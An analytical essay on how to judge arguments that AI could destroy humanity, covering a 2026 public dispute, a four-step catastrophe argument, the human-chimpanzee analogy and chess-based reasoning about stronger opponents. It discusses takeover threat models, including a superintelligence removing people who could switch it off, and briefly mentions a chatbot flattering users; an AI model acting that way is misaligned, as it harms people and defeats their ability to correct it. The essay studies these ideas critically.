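# AI catastrophe as a reasoning exercise and as a forecast: how the difference affects the way arguments are judged

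## What is the difference between a reasoning exercise and a forecast?

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity come in two forms. A reasoning exercise works out what follows from stated assumptions and leaves open how likely those assumptions are. A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is in the actual world, ideally with a date and a way to check it. A fire engineer who calculates how fast smoke would fill a stairwell if the second floor caught fire is doing a reasoning exercise, and whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on whether the building ever burns. An insurer setting the premium for the same building is making a forecast and has to know how often such buildings burn.

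Both the exercise and the forecast concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The arguments are usually about superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. The worry is that such a system would be misaligned, meaning that its goals would conflict with what its developers or humanity want. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this argument to a wide audience. In the autumn of 2026 the argument became front-page news, and most people who took part in the debate moved between exercise and forecast without saying so.

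### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (quoted in Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our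 lives*, 2026).

Coxon and Hubinger made different sorts of statement. Coxon reported what other people believe, used the word "could", and gave a date but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability and a date. The press soon blended the two. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and deadline, producing a forecast that neither man had made (Chen's own summary under the headline keeps the two apart). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the proviso "without proper safeguards", which is not in the words Stanciuc quotes. With the proviso, the number applies only to a world where safeguards fail or never arrive. Read literally, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives the probability that extinction is possible,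 not that it will happen. The writers may not have meant to mislead, but each rewording changes what evidence would count for or against the claim.

In a second dispute at the same time, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, repeated his view that most of the doomsday scenarios are "preposterous", and suggested that any bet between them should be on verifiable predictions rather than an audience vote. He also argues that people who fear these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can know only what it learns from observation and experiment.

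Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on 6 October that no theory of intelligence is necessary. Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that its successors will be more so. Alexander concedes that progress will level off at some point, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to put that point just below human ability.

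Pinker wrote again, at much greater length, on 23 November. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*, a scenario (a detailed story of one way that events could go) that Alexander helped to write. He then remarks that this forecast of doomsday "is not just a thought experiment", because Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker is right about this, since someone who publishes odds has made a forecast and should give readers evidence about the actual world, however the argument began.

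Pinker is less careful about the date. He notes that Alexander hasn't given one, then cites 2027 as the year given as most likely in the scenario, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. But the killing in the scene he had just quoted happens in mid-2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier stage of the story.

Alexander and Pinker disagree less than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, that both call AI dangerous and both want governments to regulate it. Much of their remaining disagreement is about the odds of catastrophe. Pinker, as quoted by Robbins, dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points".

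### Four claims that people run together

"AI could kill everyone" may mean that catastrophe is possible, that it would follow if certain conditions held, that it is likely, or that it is likely by a given date. Evidence that matters a lot for judging one of these claims can be useless for judging another.

To call a catastrophe **possible** is to claim that nothing we know rules it out. One supports the claim by describing a route to the catastrophe that breaks no known law, and refutes it by showing that every such route is closed. Idle Words' sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (2016) gives an example of a refutation. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The worry was legitimate, because two nitrogen nuclei forced together can form magnesium and an alpha particle and release 17.7 million electronvolts, and the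 fireball would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. The Los Alamos physicists analysed whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions are simple and well understood. Nobody has laws of that kind for the behaviour of very capable AI systems, so nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe in the same way. The claim that one is possible is therefore easy to defend, but it is also weak, because a great many terrible things are possible in this sense and most of them never happen.

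A **conditional claim** has the form "if A, then B", and it can be true even if A never happens. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a conditional claim. People can support such a claim by deriving B from A, or by citing past cases where something like A held and B followed. The best-known comparison is with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. A gap in the derivation or a case of A without B counts against the claim, but evidence that A will not happen does not.

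*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, finds one step of the book's case obvious from family life. Small children lie to one parent about what the other said, unaware that parents can text each other, and are astonished when an adult works out what happened from a pool of superglue on the floor. The reviewer reasons that if any being had that sort of advantage over an adult, the adult had better hope it was friendly. The example is good support for the claim that a large gap in planning ability tends to decide a contest, but it gives no reason to think such a contest is coming, and the reviewer is careful to keep the point conditional.

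Anyone who claims that catastrophe is **likely** has to show both that the conditions for it will be met and that disaster follows from them. Alexander's odds are a claim of this sort, without a date. A number like his is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim, rather than a counted frequency such as the share of houses that burn in a year. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger's figure because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and the numbers in circulation are subjective credences that rest mostly on prior belief and judgement.

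Surveys collect such credences but do not turn them into frequencies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This shows that worry is not limited to company staff. As evidence that the catastrophe will happen, the survey is expert testimony, and no expert's predictions about this kind of event have yet been tested. The survey question also covers more than extinction, so its 10% and Hubinger's do not measure the same thing.

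An argument against the likelihood claim needs evidence that one of the conditions will fail, such as evidence that developers will stop in time or will find a reliable way to give AI systems the goals they intend. Some popular objections don't provide such evidence. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed. If that were true, it would be a reason to distrust the industry's testimony, but the probability of catastrophe would still have to be estimated from other evidence.

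A claim that catastrophe is likely **by a given date** also depends on how fast AI progresses. Trends in the rate of progress support it, and a slowdown would count against it without refuting the undated claim. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes a related point about a wider set of predictions, that AI will soon automate AI research, become superintelligent and transform the world. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments show, at most, that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale. Such arguments can seriously weaken a forecast for 2030 but have much less force against one for this century.

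Dates make forecasts easier to check, but they help less with extinction because nobody would be left to check a forecast that came true. If everyone is alive in September 2036, that will not refute Hubinger's estimate, since odds of a little above 10% leave nearly 90% for that outcome. Predictions about smaller, earlier events are more useful. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. This is some evidence against the group's judgment, at least on the pace of AI, though one surprise does not prove a 2.3% estimate wrong.

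Anyone who accepts a high probability of catastrophe by 2036 must also accept that catastrophe is likely eventually, and that it is possible. The conditional claim is not part of this sequence, because a person can believe firmly that a hostile superintelligence would destroy us and also believe that there will never be one.

### The basic argument in four steps

Most versions of the argument reduce to this:

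1. Developers build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Those systems pursue goals.
3. Some of those goals conflict with ours.
4. The systems prevail.

Only step 1 is a plain prediction. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are each conditional on all the steps before them: if developers build such systems, the systems will pursue goals; if they pursue goals, some of those goals will conflict with ours; and if there is a conflict, we will lose it. Someone making a forecast has to defend all four steps, while someone offering a reasoning exercise typically grants the first three and asks about the last.

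Steps 3 and 4 also depend on matters of degree. Almost any two agents have some conflicting goals, and a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking is already working against their interests in a small way. The conflict in step 3 has to be serious enough for the system to gain by removing or overpowering people. "Prevail" in step 4 has to mean a victory from which humanity does not recover, so a system that did great harm before its operators shut it down would not have prevailed. An argument can look sound because it uses "conflict" in the mild sense to establish step 3 and in the serious sense to reach step 4.

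The exchange between Pinker and Alexander mainly concerns step 1. Pinker's point that intelligence is a mechanism with particular strengths counts against that step, and perhaps against step 4, since a system that must learn by experiment cannot overcome every obstacle by reasoning alone. Alexander's reply about successive GPT models defends step 1, and there the evidence of 2026 favours him. Williams reports that the length of software task an AI system can complete half the time has been doubling every three to four months since 2024, and that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But a proof in number theory is not evidence about whether a system's goals conflict with ours, so Alexander could win the argument about intelligence and still have most of his forecast to defend.

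Hubinger also admits that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This bears on step 3 because it removes one reason for confidence that the system's goals will be good. It does not establish the step, since the lack of a method for ensuring good goals is not evidence that the goals will be bad.

Coxon's proposals aim at step 1. He hopes American companies will agree to pace their work, and thinks preventing a global race may take measures as drastic as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Even if steps 2 to 4 are all correct, the catastrophe could still be improbable, because enough people might believe them and act in time. A reader who expects that to happen can put the probability of catastrophe low without finding fault in the exercise.

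### Two opposite errors

One error is to fault a reasoning exercise for lacking data. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complains that discussions of the AI threat are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and other sources of knowledge, and that the participants start from a couple of assumptions and lay out a chain of abstract reasoning. The second complaint fails as a criticism of a reasoning exercise, because an exercise consists of reasoning from assumptions. The way to attack it is to find the link that does not hold. Pinker also calls the added assumptions dubious, which is a fair objection to anyone who asserts them as fact, but the objection would be stronger if it named the assumption and gave the reason for doubt. By November 2026 he had a forecast with odds to assess, so it was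 reasonable to demand evidence.

Gold's essay is an example of the same demand aimed at the right target. Gold doesn't object to people explaining how things could go wrong and warning the public, only to their attaching a probability. Readers may think Gold too strict about what can justify a probability, but the complaint is about a forecast, and a forecast does need a justification for its probability.

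The opposite error is to treat a valid exercise as proof that the event is likely. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It follows that the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises are jointly, and the argument by itself guarantees no more than that:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all true)

Suppose the superglue story leaves a reader certain of step 4, that humans would lose such a conflict with such systems. If the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the first three steps all come true, the argument supports a 5% chance of catastrophe. A reader who finishes the review convinced that we are probably going to die has treated the certainty of the last step as if it applied to the whole argument. A low probability for the argument's premises also does not by itself make catastrophe improbable, because it could happen in a way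 these four steps leave out, such as people using an obedient AI system to make a weapon.

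## What does comparing humans with chimpanzees show about AI?

The most familiar support for step 4, that very capable AI systems would prevail in a conflict with people, is a comparison between humans and other apes. Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger than humans but less intelligent, and their survival now depends on what humans do. This is a worst-case analogy, a comparison with a past case in which the less powerful party fared very badly. Some people use it to prove that such a relation between two kinds of mind is possible, some to help an audience imagine it, and some as evidence that it usually happens. The analogy is a good proof of possibility but poor evidence of what usually happens.

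### From the gorillas to a "second species"

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and that a modest advantage in general intelligence let each human generation build on the achievements of the one before. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that if people built machines with more general intelligence than their own, humanity's fate would likewise depend on the machines.

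Bostrom's 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* compares Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are much alike, and their last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago, which Bostrom thinks is too recent for complicated new machinery to have evolved. He concludes that a few fairly minor changes took apes from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. This adds to the preface a reason to think that a small difference in design can make a very large difference in power.

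The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, "the gorilla problem", in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Russell treats this as a question for engineers, and his account of the danger doesn't depend on the comparison with apes. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) attributes the danger to the objectives people give to machines. People cannot state what they want completely and correctly, and a highly competent machine would pursue the objectives as stated.

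Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) calls the same idea the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because they can coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AI systems will eventually be better at the tasks that give humans this control, and if they don't obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. When Ngo restates the argument at the end, he adds the premises that the systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals and that those goals will be misaligned by default. He has to argue for these premises separately, because comparing humans with other apes doesn't show what goals training will give an AI system.

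Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the chimpanzee comparison more narrowly in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, had argued that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, is impossible. His reasons included that intelligence depends on its environment, that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and that the cleverest people do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that reasons like these would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, even though humans have walked on the Moon and the smartest chimpanzees aren't building rockets. He said explicitly that he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

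### Control and incomprehension

The comparison contains two claims. The first is that the more capable species comes to control the fate of the less capable one. The second is that the less capable species cannot understand how this happens.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second claim with an air conditioner that works by compressing a gas. Someone shown the design in 1517 couldn't tell that it was a good way to cool a house until they saw it working, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is of the same sort as the gap between people today and people in 1517, but much larger.

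The air conditioner example shows that ignorance alone can keep people from seeing the point of a plan, which is a weaker claim than the one about chimpanzees. A person from 1517 had the same kind of brain as a person today and could have learned the missing physics from a patient teacher, whereas a chimpanzee could not. The example doesn't answer the harder question of whether there are plans that people could never grasp, even with an explanation.

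The claim about power and the claim about understanding can each be true without the other. A prisoner understands how the guards keep control, and most people cannot follow Witten's physics although he has no power over them. Only the claim about power is essential to the argument for catastrophe. The claim about understanding matters because people who cannot see how a plan works will find it harder to defend themselves, and because it would mean that those who worry about catastrophe need not say in advance how an AI would win.

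### What would have to carry over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the standard form of an argument by analogy. One case (the source) resembles another (the target) in some known respects, and the source has a further feature. From this one concludes that the target has the same feature or a similar one, though the conclusion never follows with certainty.

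Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1966 writing the two cases in an analogy side by side in columns. The rows show likenesses and differences between the cases, and each column shows the connections within one case, which Hesse held should be causal. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets is weak by this standard. Mars, like the Earth, orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has at least one moon. But Reid had not shown that any of these things makes the Earth habitable, so adding more likenesses of the same kind would not have helped him.

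Here is the ape comparison in Hesse's layout:

| | Humans and chimpanzees | AI systems and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Humans reason and plan far better | AI systems would reason and plan far better (assumed) |
| Early advantage of the other side | Chimpanzees are stronger | Humans hold the power stations, chip factories and weapons |
| Competing needs | Both use the same forests | Both would use energy, land and materials |
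| Origin | Humans evolved, and no ape planned it | Humans design, train and test the systems |
| Language and accumulated technology | Only humans have them | Both sides would have them |
| Reproduction | A skilled adult takes 20 years or more to raise | A system could copy itself in minutes |
| Outcome | The fate of chimpanzees depends on humans | The fate of humans would depend on AI systems (inferred) |

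The first three rows are likenesses and the next three are differences. Rapid copying favours the machines, but the difference in origin favours people, because apes had no chance to design humans to be safe. Those who use the comparison recognise this advantage. Bostrom goes on to say in his preface that humans have one advantage, since they get to build the machines. Russell, in Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, thinks that people might coexist with such systems indefinitely, and even flourish, if they work out how to design safety in from the beginning.

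Paul Bartha, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, sets two requirements for a good analogy, so counting rows isn't enough. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature one wants to infer, and no critical difference can prevent the same connection from holding in the target. In the comparison with chimpanzees, the supposed connection is that greater ability gave humans control, but this leaves open which ability.

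AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page that collects the argument and criticisms of it, lists two reasons why the comparison doesn't clearly show that smarter machines would control humans. One is that a calculator is better at sums than any human but has no power over anyone. The other is that humans may owe their position more to communicating and storing information through culture than to what any single brain can do. If individual intelligence gave humans control, a much more intelligent machine would have the same advantage over us. But if language and culture did, humans already have those, and people worried about AI must explain what further advantage would put machines in control. Humans dominate chimpanzees under either explanation, so the argument has to be about how humans gained their power.

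### How much one case can prove

A single example, even a hand-picked one, is enough to prove that something can happen. A black swan proves that not all swans are white, however hard someone searched for it. Similarly, humans' power over chimpanzees disproves the claims that no kind of mind could ever put another kind entirely in its power and that differences in intelligence never make much practical difference. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet successfully uses the comparison in this way. But the comparison can defeat only general objections. It doesn't disprove the argument that humans have a particular defence that chimpanzees lacked.

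The comparison is a useful illustration but needs care. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom answers people who would simply switch a dangerous system off by asking why the chimpanzees haven't flicked the off switch to humanity. The chimpanzees had reasons to, but humans anticipate threats and plan around them. The example makes the idea of an intelligent adversary vivid in a few words. Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses the species comparison when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. He likes it as a prompt for intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic". However, an audience also takes in parts of the picture that nobody has argued for, such as a single rival species with appetites like ours.

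The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is weakest as evidence of how often greater capability leads to control. Estimating that would require a sample of pairs with capability gaps of different sizes, and a count of how often the more capable side took control. A single case chosen because it went badly is almost no help in estimating that frequency.

A small calculation shows why. Imagine 100 independent pairs of species, each with one clearly more intelligent member. In one possible world the more intelligent species ends up in control 5% of the time, and in another 95% of the time. A writer searches all 100 pairs for a striking case of control. The chance of finding at least one is

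1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4% in the first world

and practically 100% in the second. Hearing the writer's example therefore gives a reader next to no help in deciding which world they live in. If the writer had drawn one pair at random and it had turned out to be a case of control, the same fact would favour the second world by 19 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the presentation of an analogy is "always partisan", since an advocate will stress the likenesses and a critic the differences. The choice of the case itself is just as partisan.

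Defenders can answer that nobody searched through a hundred pairs to find this one. Humans are the only species with really general intelligence, so theirs is the only relevant case and not a biased selection. This is a fair reply, but it leaves a sample of one. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky explains Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after M successes and N failures as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). He doesn't apply it to apes. Counting the rise of humans as one success would raise the estimate from 1/2 with no cases to 2/3 with one. That change is modest, and it assumes that the contest between AI and humans is another draw from the same process, which is the point in dispute. Adding gorillas, wolves and cattle doesn't enlarge the sample much, because the same species won every time.

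The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no general pattern of more intelligent animals wiping out or ruling less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees, for example, live alongside less intelligent lions and leopards, which quite often kill them, and they don't reshape their surroundings for their own purposes. The post suggests that humans crossed some threshold that no other animal has reached. There may be another threshold between humans and future AI, but the post treats this as an open question and finds no reason to be, for example, 90% confident that there is one. AI Impacts similarly points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not come to dominate them.

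Several people replied beneath the post with suggestions for what the next threshold might be. An AI system could copy itself, and the copies could share the same goals. It could be expert in every field at once, so a result in one field wouldn't go unnoticed in another for years. It could also run fast. To illustrate this, one commenter imagines waking for a single day each month while everyone else carries on, and thinks the changes would be overwhelming after a few such days. These arguments no longer rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, and they are better than "smarter wins" because researchers can investigate each of them in actual systems.

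The comparison can still be useful to a forecaster. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The similarity was a good reason to run the tests, which then provided the reason to believe his guess. The comparison with chimpanzees is likewise a reason to investigate whether people could lose control of AI, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

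### Can the human advantage happen twice?

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, disputes the causal link. He agrees that humans beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks, but not all. Chimpanzees have better working memory and apparently beat people at some video games. In his view, the decisive differences are that humans can learn language, learn readily from each other and cooperate within their groups. Those differences led to two steps that he calls "zero-to-one" because each gave humans something chimpanzees lack entirely.

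One step was symbolic language, and with it science. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could improve those predictions, but humans have already taken the step from no physics to physics. The other step was cumulative technology. Many animals use tools, but only humans keep improving the tools of their ancestors. Humans now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, while other animals get energy only from their food. Future systems may harvest more, which Vinding regards as a difference of quantity.

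He also has a point about timing. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics and science as we do, but for most of the history of the species there was no culture to teach them. The enormous gap in power opened long after the biological split from chimpanzees. So it is a mistake, Vinding argues, to look at the gap, put it down to better brains, and expect a better brain in one machine to produce another gap like it. (He adds, from chess ratings, that the best humans may already be fairly close to the best possible player.)

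Yudkowsky had already given one answer in his reply to Chollet, who had made a related point about civilisation. Human players built up their knowledge of the board game Go over a very long time, by playing and teaching each other. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself. Accumulated culture did not keep humans ahead at Go, and Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the more general problems that humans solve. But Go differs from some of those problems in at least one relevant way. It has fixed rules and the program got the result of each game immediately, whereas a system doing biology has to wait for cells to grow. Yudkowsky accepts that some experience is necessary, but objects to assuming that the amount must be large.

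The importance of culture can also count against Vinding's argument. If power comes from accumulated knowledge, a system that learns from an enormous part of what people have written starts with much of that knowledge. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that someone in 1950 with the computers and code to train a modern language model could not have got it to do very much, because there was no internet to train it on.

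A more basic problem is that people could lose control without a zero-to-one gap. Human societies have conquered other human societies that also had language and technology. Vinding is right that the chimpanzee comparison is a poor measure of how far ahead an AI system would be, and he makes a serious argument against the idea that a single machine would suddenly outgrow the rest of civilisation. But his argument isn't a reason to think people would stay in charge, and he says he is not making a case for complacency.

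Vinding quotes two writers who dispute the second claim, that humans would be unable to understand what was happening. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, whereas humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of the mind that apply to many possible minds. Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, considers a much more extreme case, a computer built around an entire star. He can still say how much computing it could do, and that the speed of light would delay messages between several such computers. He could also use game theory to work out something about how the patterns of information inside would compete for finite resources.

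Hanson and Naam refute the goldfish version of the claim, but knowing the general limits on a mind is different from recognising what a particular plan is for. The person looking at the air conditioner in 1517 could think abstractly and knew a good deal about people and what they want, yet still couldn't have seen why the machine would cool the room. With the physics Naam cites, we can rule out a plan that involves sending messages faster than light, but we can't pick out the dangerous design from a thousand harmless ones that obey the same laws.

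### Which capacities produce the helplessness?

Mike Brock's *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) criticizes podcast guests who describe what humans can do to animals and invite listeners to imagine being the animal. Brock wants the host to ask which of the animal's properties we are supposed to have in relation to the software, and how anyone established that. The comparison helps listeners picture helplessness, he argues, but doesn't identify the capacities that would put us in the gorilla's place. Someone making the argument has to identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Instead, he says, the argument moves from the machine being better at a task to its being generally smarter, and from there to its pursuing a future of its own choosing.

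This rule is close to what Bartha asks for, put more bluntly, and it works well for arguments made on podcasts. It is less fair to the written versions, which go beyond "much smarter" and make claims specific enough to be wrong. Ngo names the capacities people use to coordinate societies and deploy technology. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, and he rejects a single scale of intelligence as firmly as Brock does. Yudkowsky suggests that a system able to work out which proteins to build for a given purpose could make its own biological machinery and would then depend much less on the human economy.

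Brock also reports that Bostrom, in a different paper, defines intelligence roughly as the capacity for finding means to an end. It is then nearly true by definition that a more intelligent system is better at achieving its goals. The factual question is whether developers will build systems with far more of this capacity than people have, across the kinds of task that matter in a conflict, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help answer it.

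### The bees

Other comparisons turn out better for the weaker species. If bees had worried in 10,000 BC that humans would become immensely powerful, and that this carried some risk for bees, they would have been right. But humans need bees to pollinate crops, so they have a reason to keep them alive and even to look after them. Perhaps AI systems will find humans useful in a similar way. Or they might avoid us, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, or take no more interest in us than we do in plankton. People who prefer these comparisons point out that most relations between powerful and weak species have not ended in extermination.

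Honeybees were chosen as an example because they have fared well under humans, so they are as poor a guide as gorillas to how often weaker species fare well. They do show that a much more capable species can have reasons to preserve a weaker one, which refutes the claim that a large gap in ability must end in extinction. But they are not a counterexample to the claim about control, because their fate depends on humans about as much as the fate of gorillas does.

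Defenders of the ape comparison can also reply that bees are safe because humans cannot yet replace pollination cheaply. An AI system that relied on people to run power stations and make chips would have a similar reason to keep them alive, but that reason would weaken as robots took over those jobs. People could also threaten to switch an AI system off or build a rival to it, which bees can't do to humans, so the system might have reason to remove people even if they were useful.

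A stronger species may protect a weaker one for reasons other than its usefulness. Mountain gorillas almost went extinct in the 1980s, according to Information Matters, and conservation work has since brought their number up to around 1,000. They recovered because enough people wanted gorillas to exist. If AI systems ever had as much power over humans as humans have over gorillas, a great deal would depend on whether their goals included human survival, and those goals would depend on how people built and trained them.

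## Can you predict that a stronger opponent will win without predicting how?

Yes, a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves are coming. When asked how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, people who worry about AI reply that they can't describe its plan any more than the beginner can describe the grandmaster's, and that this is no reason to expect humanity to win. This reasoning works for chess, but it depends on several facts about chess that may not be true of AI.

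### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

Vingean uncertainty is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out the plans of a much cleverer character. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about AI, quotes Vinge's account.

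Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into a general rule. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. So anyone who builds a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves.

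Under the principle, you can't predict all of a stronger opponent's moves, but you may still be able to predict some. For example, when a player in check has only one legal move, anyone can see what it will be. The principle also applies only to people working without a machine. A reader points out in a comment on the page that someone could in theory carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pen and paper, although it would take an absurdly long time.

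Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure of the result it will bring about. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with a chess game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart and would guess the same move for either of them in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't affect his predictions about moves, but it does lead him to predict that Kasparov will win, and a win for Mr. G would count against that prediction.

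Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He finds this remarkable. A commenter on the essay does not, and compares it to a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, because the heating responds to the weather. The friend and Kasparov likewise adapt their turns and moves to the circumstances, so the result can stay the same.

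### Why there is no paradox

Suppose that a player could make any of several moves, m₁, m₂ and so on. The player's chance of winning is

P(win) = P(m₁) × P(win after m₁) + P(m₂) × P(win after m₂) + …

with one term for every possible move. This is an average of the chances of winning after each move, weighted by how likely each move is. The weights have to add up to 1, but they can be spread as thinly as you like. If the player would very probably win after every one of the moves, then the average is also close to 1.

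For example, suppose you are playing Deep Blue and it has 20 legal moves. Ten look natural to you, and you give each of them an 8% chance. The other ten look odd, and you give each of them 2%. You think Deep Blue wins 98% of the time after a natural-looking move and 99.5% of the time after an odd one. Then

P(Deep Blue wins) = 10 × 0.08 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.983

You are 98% sure of the result, although you can't name a single move with more than an 8% chance of being right.

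### An opponent who moves at random

Being unable to predict someone's moves is not in itself a reason to expect them to win. Arbital makes this clear with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position RandomBlue holds a lottery among the legal moves, using exactly the odds that you would give for Deep Blue's move. You are now just as uncertain about the next move as you were before, but your expectations about the game are completely different. RandomBlue plays an odd-looking move about one turn in five, so in a game of 40 moves it will make about eight of them, and most of these will be blunders. Here is how the two opponents might compare:

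| Kind of move | Chance of each move | Deep Blue wins after it | RandomBlue wins after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten natural-looking moves | 8% | 98% | 10% |
| Ten odd-looking moves | 2% | 99.5% | 5% |
| Overall | | 98.3% | 9% |

Your chances of winning after a given move depend on whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue made it, even though the pieces end up in the same places. One reason is that the two programs will play the rest of the game differently. The other is that Deep Blue's choice is evidence about the position. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so if that move looked bad to you, you have probably missed a strength in it and should become more pessimistic. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you learn only that a random draw produced an unlikely result, and you should become more hopeful.

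Arbital adds that the two opponents can differ like this only because you can't work out all the consequences of what you know. A perfect reasoner would give 100% to the move Deep Blue was going to make, so RandomBlue would copy Deep Blue exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* imagines asking Kasparov for the odds on his own moves and picking moves at random using those odds. The commenter expects this player to be extremely strong, since it would rarely pick a bad move.

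The contrast with RandomBlue counts against an argument people sometimes make, that we should expect the worst from AI because we can't tell what it will do. A system can be unpredictable because it is brilliant or because it is unreliable. To expect it to win, you need separate evidence that it is good at achieving its goals.

### How to read a strange move

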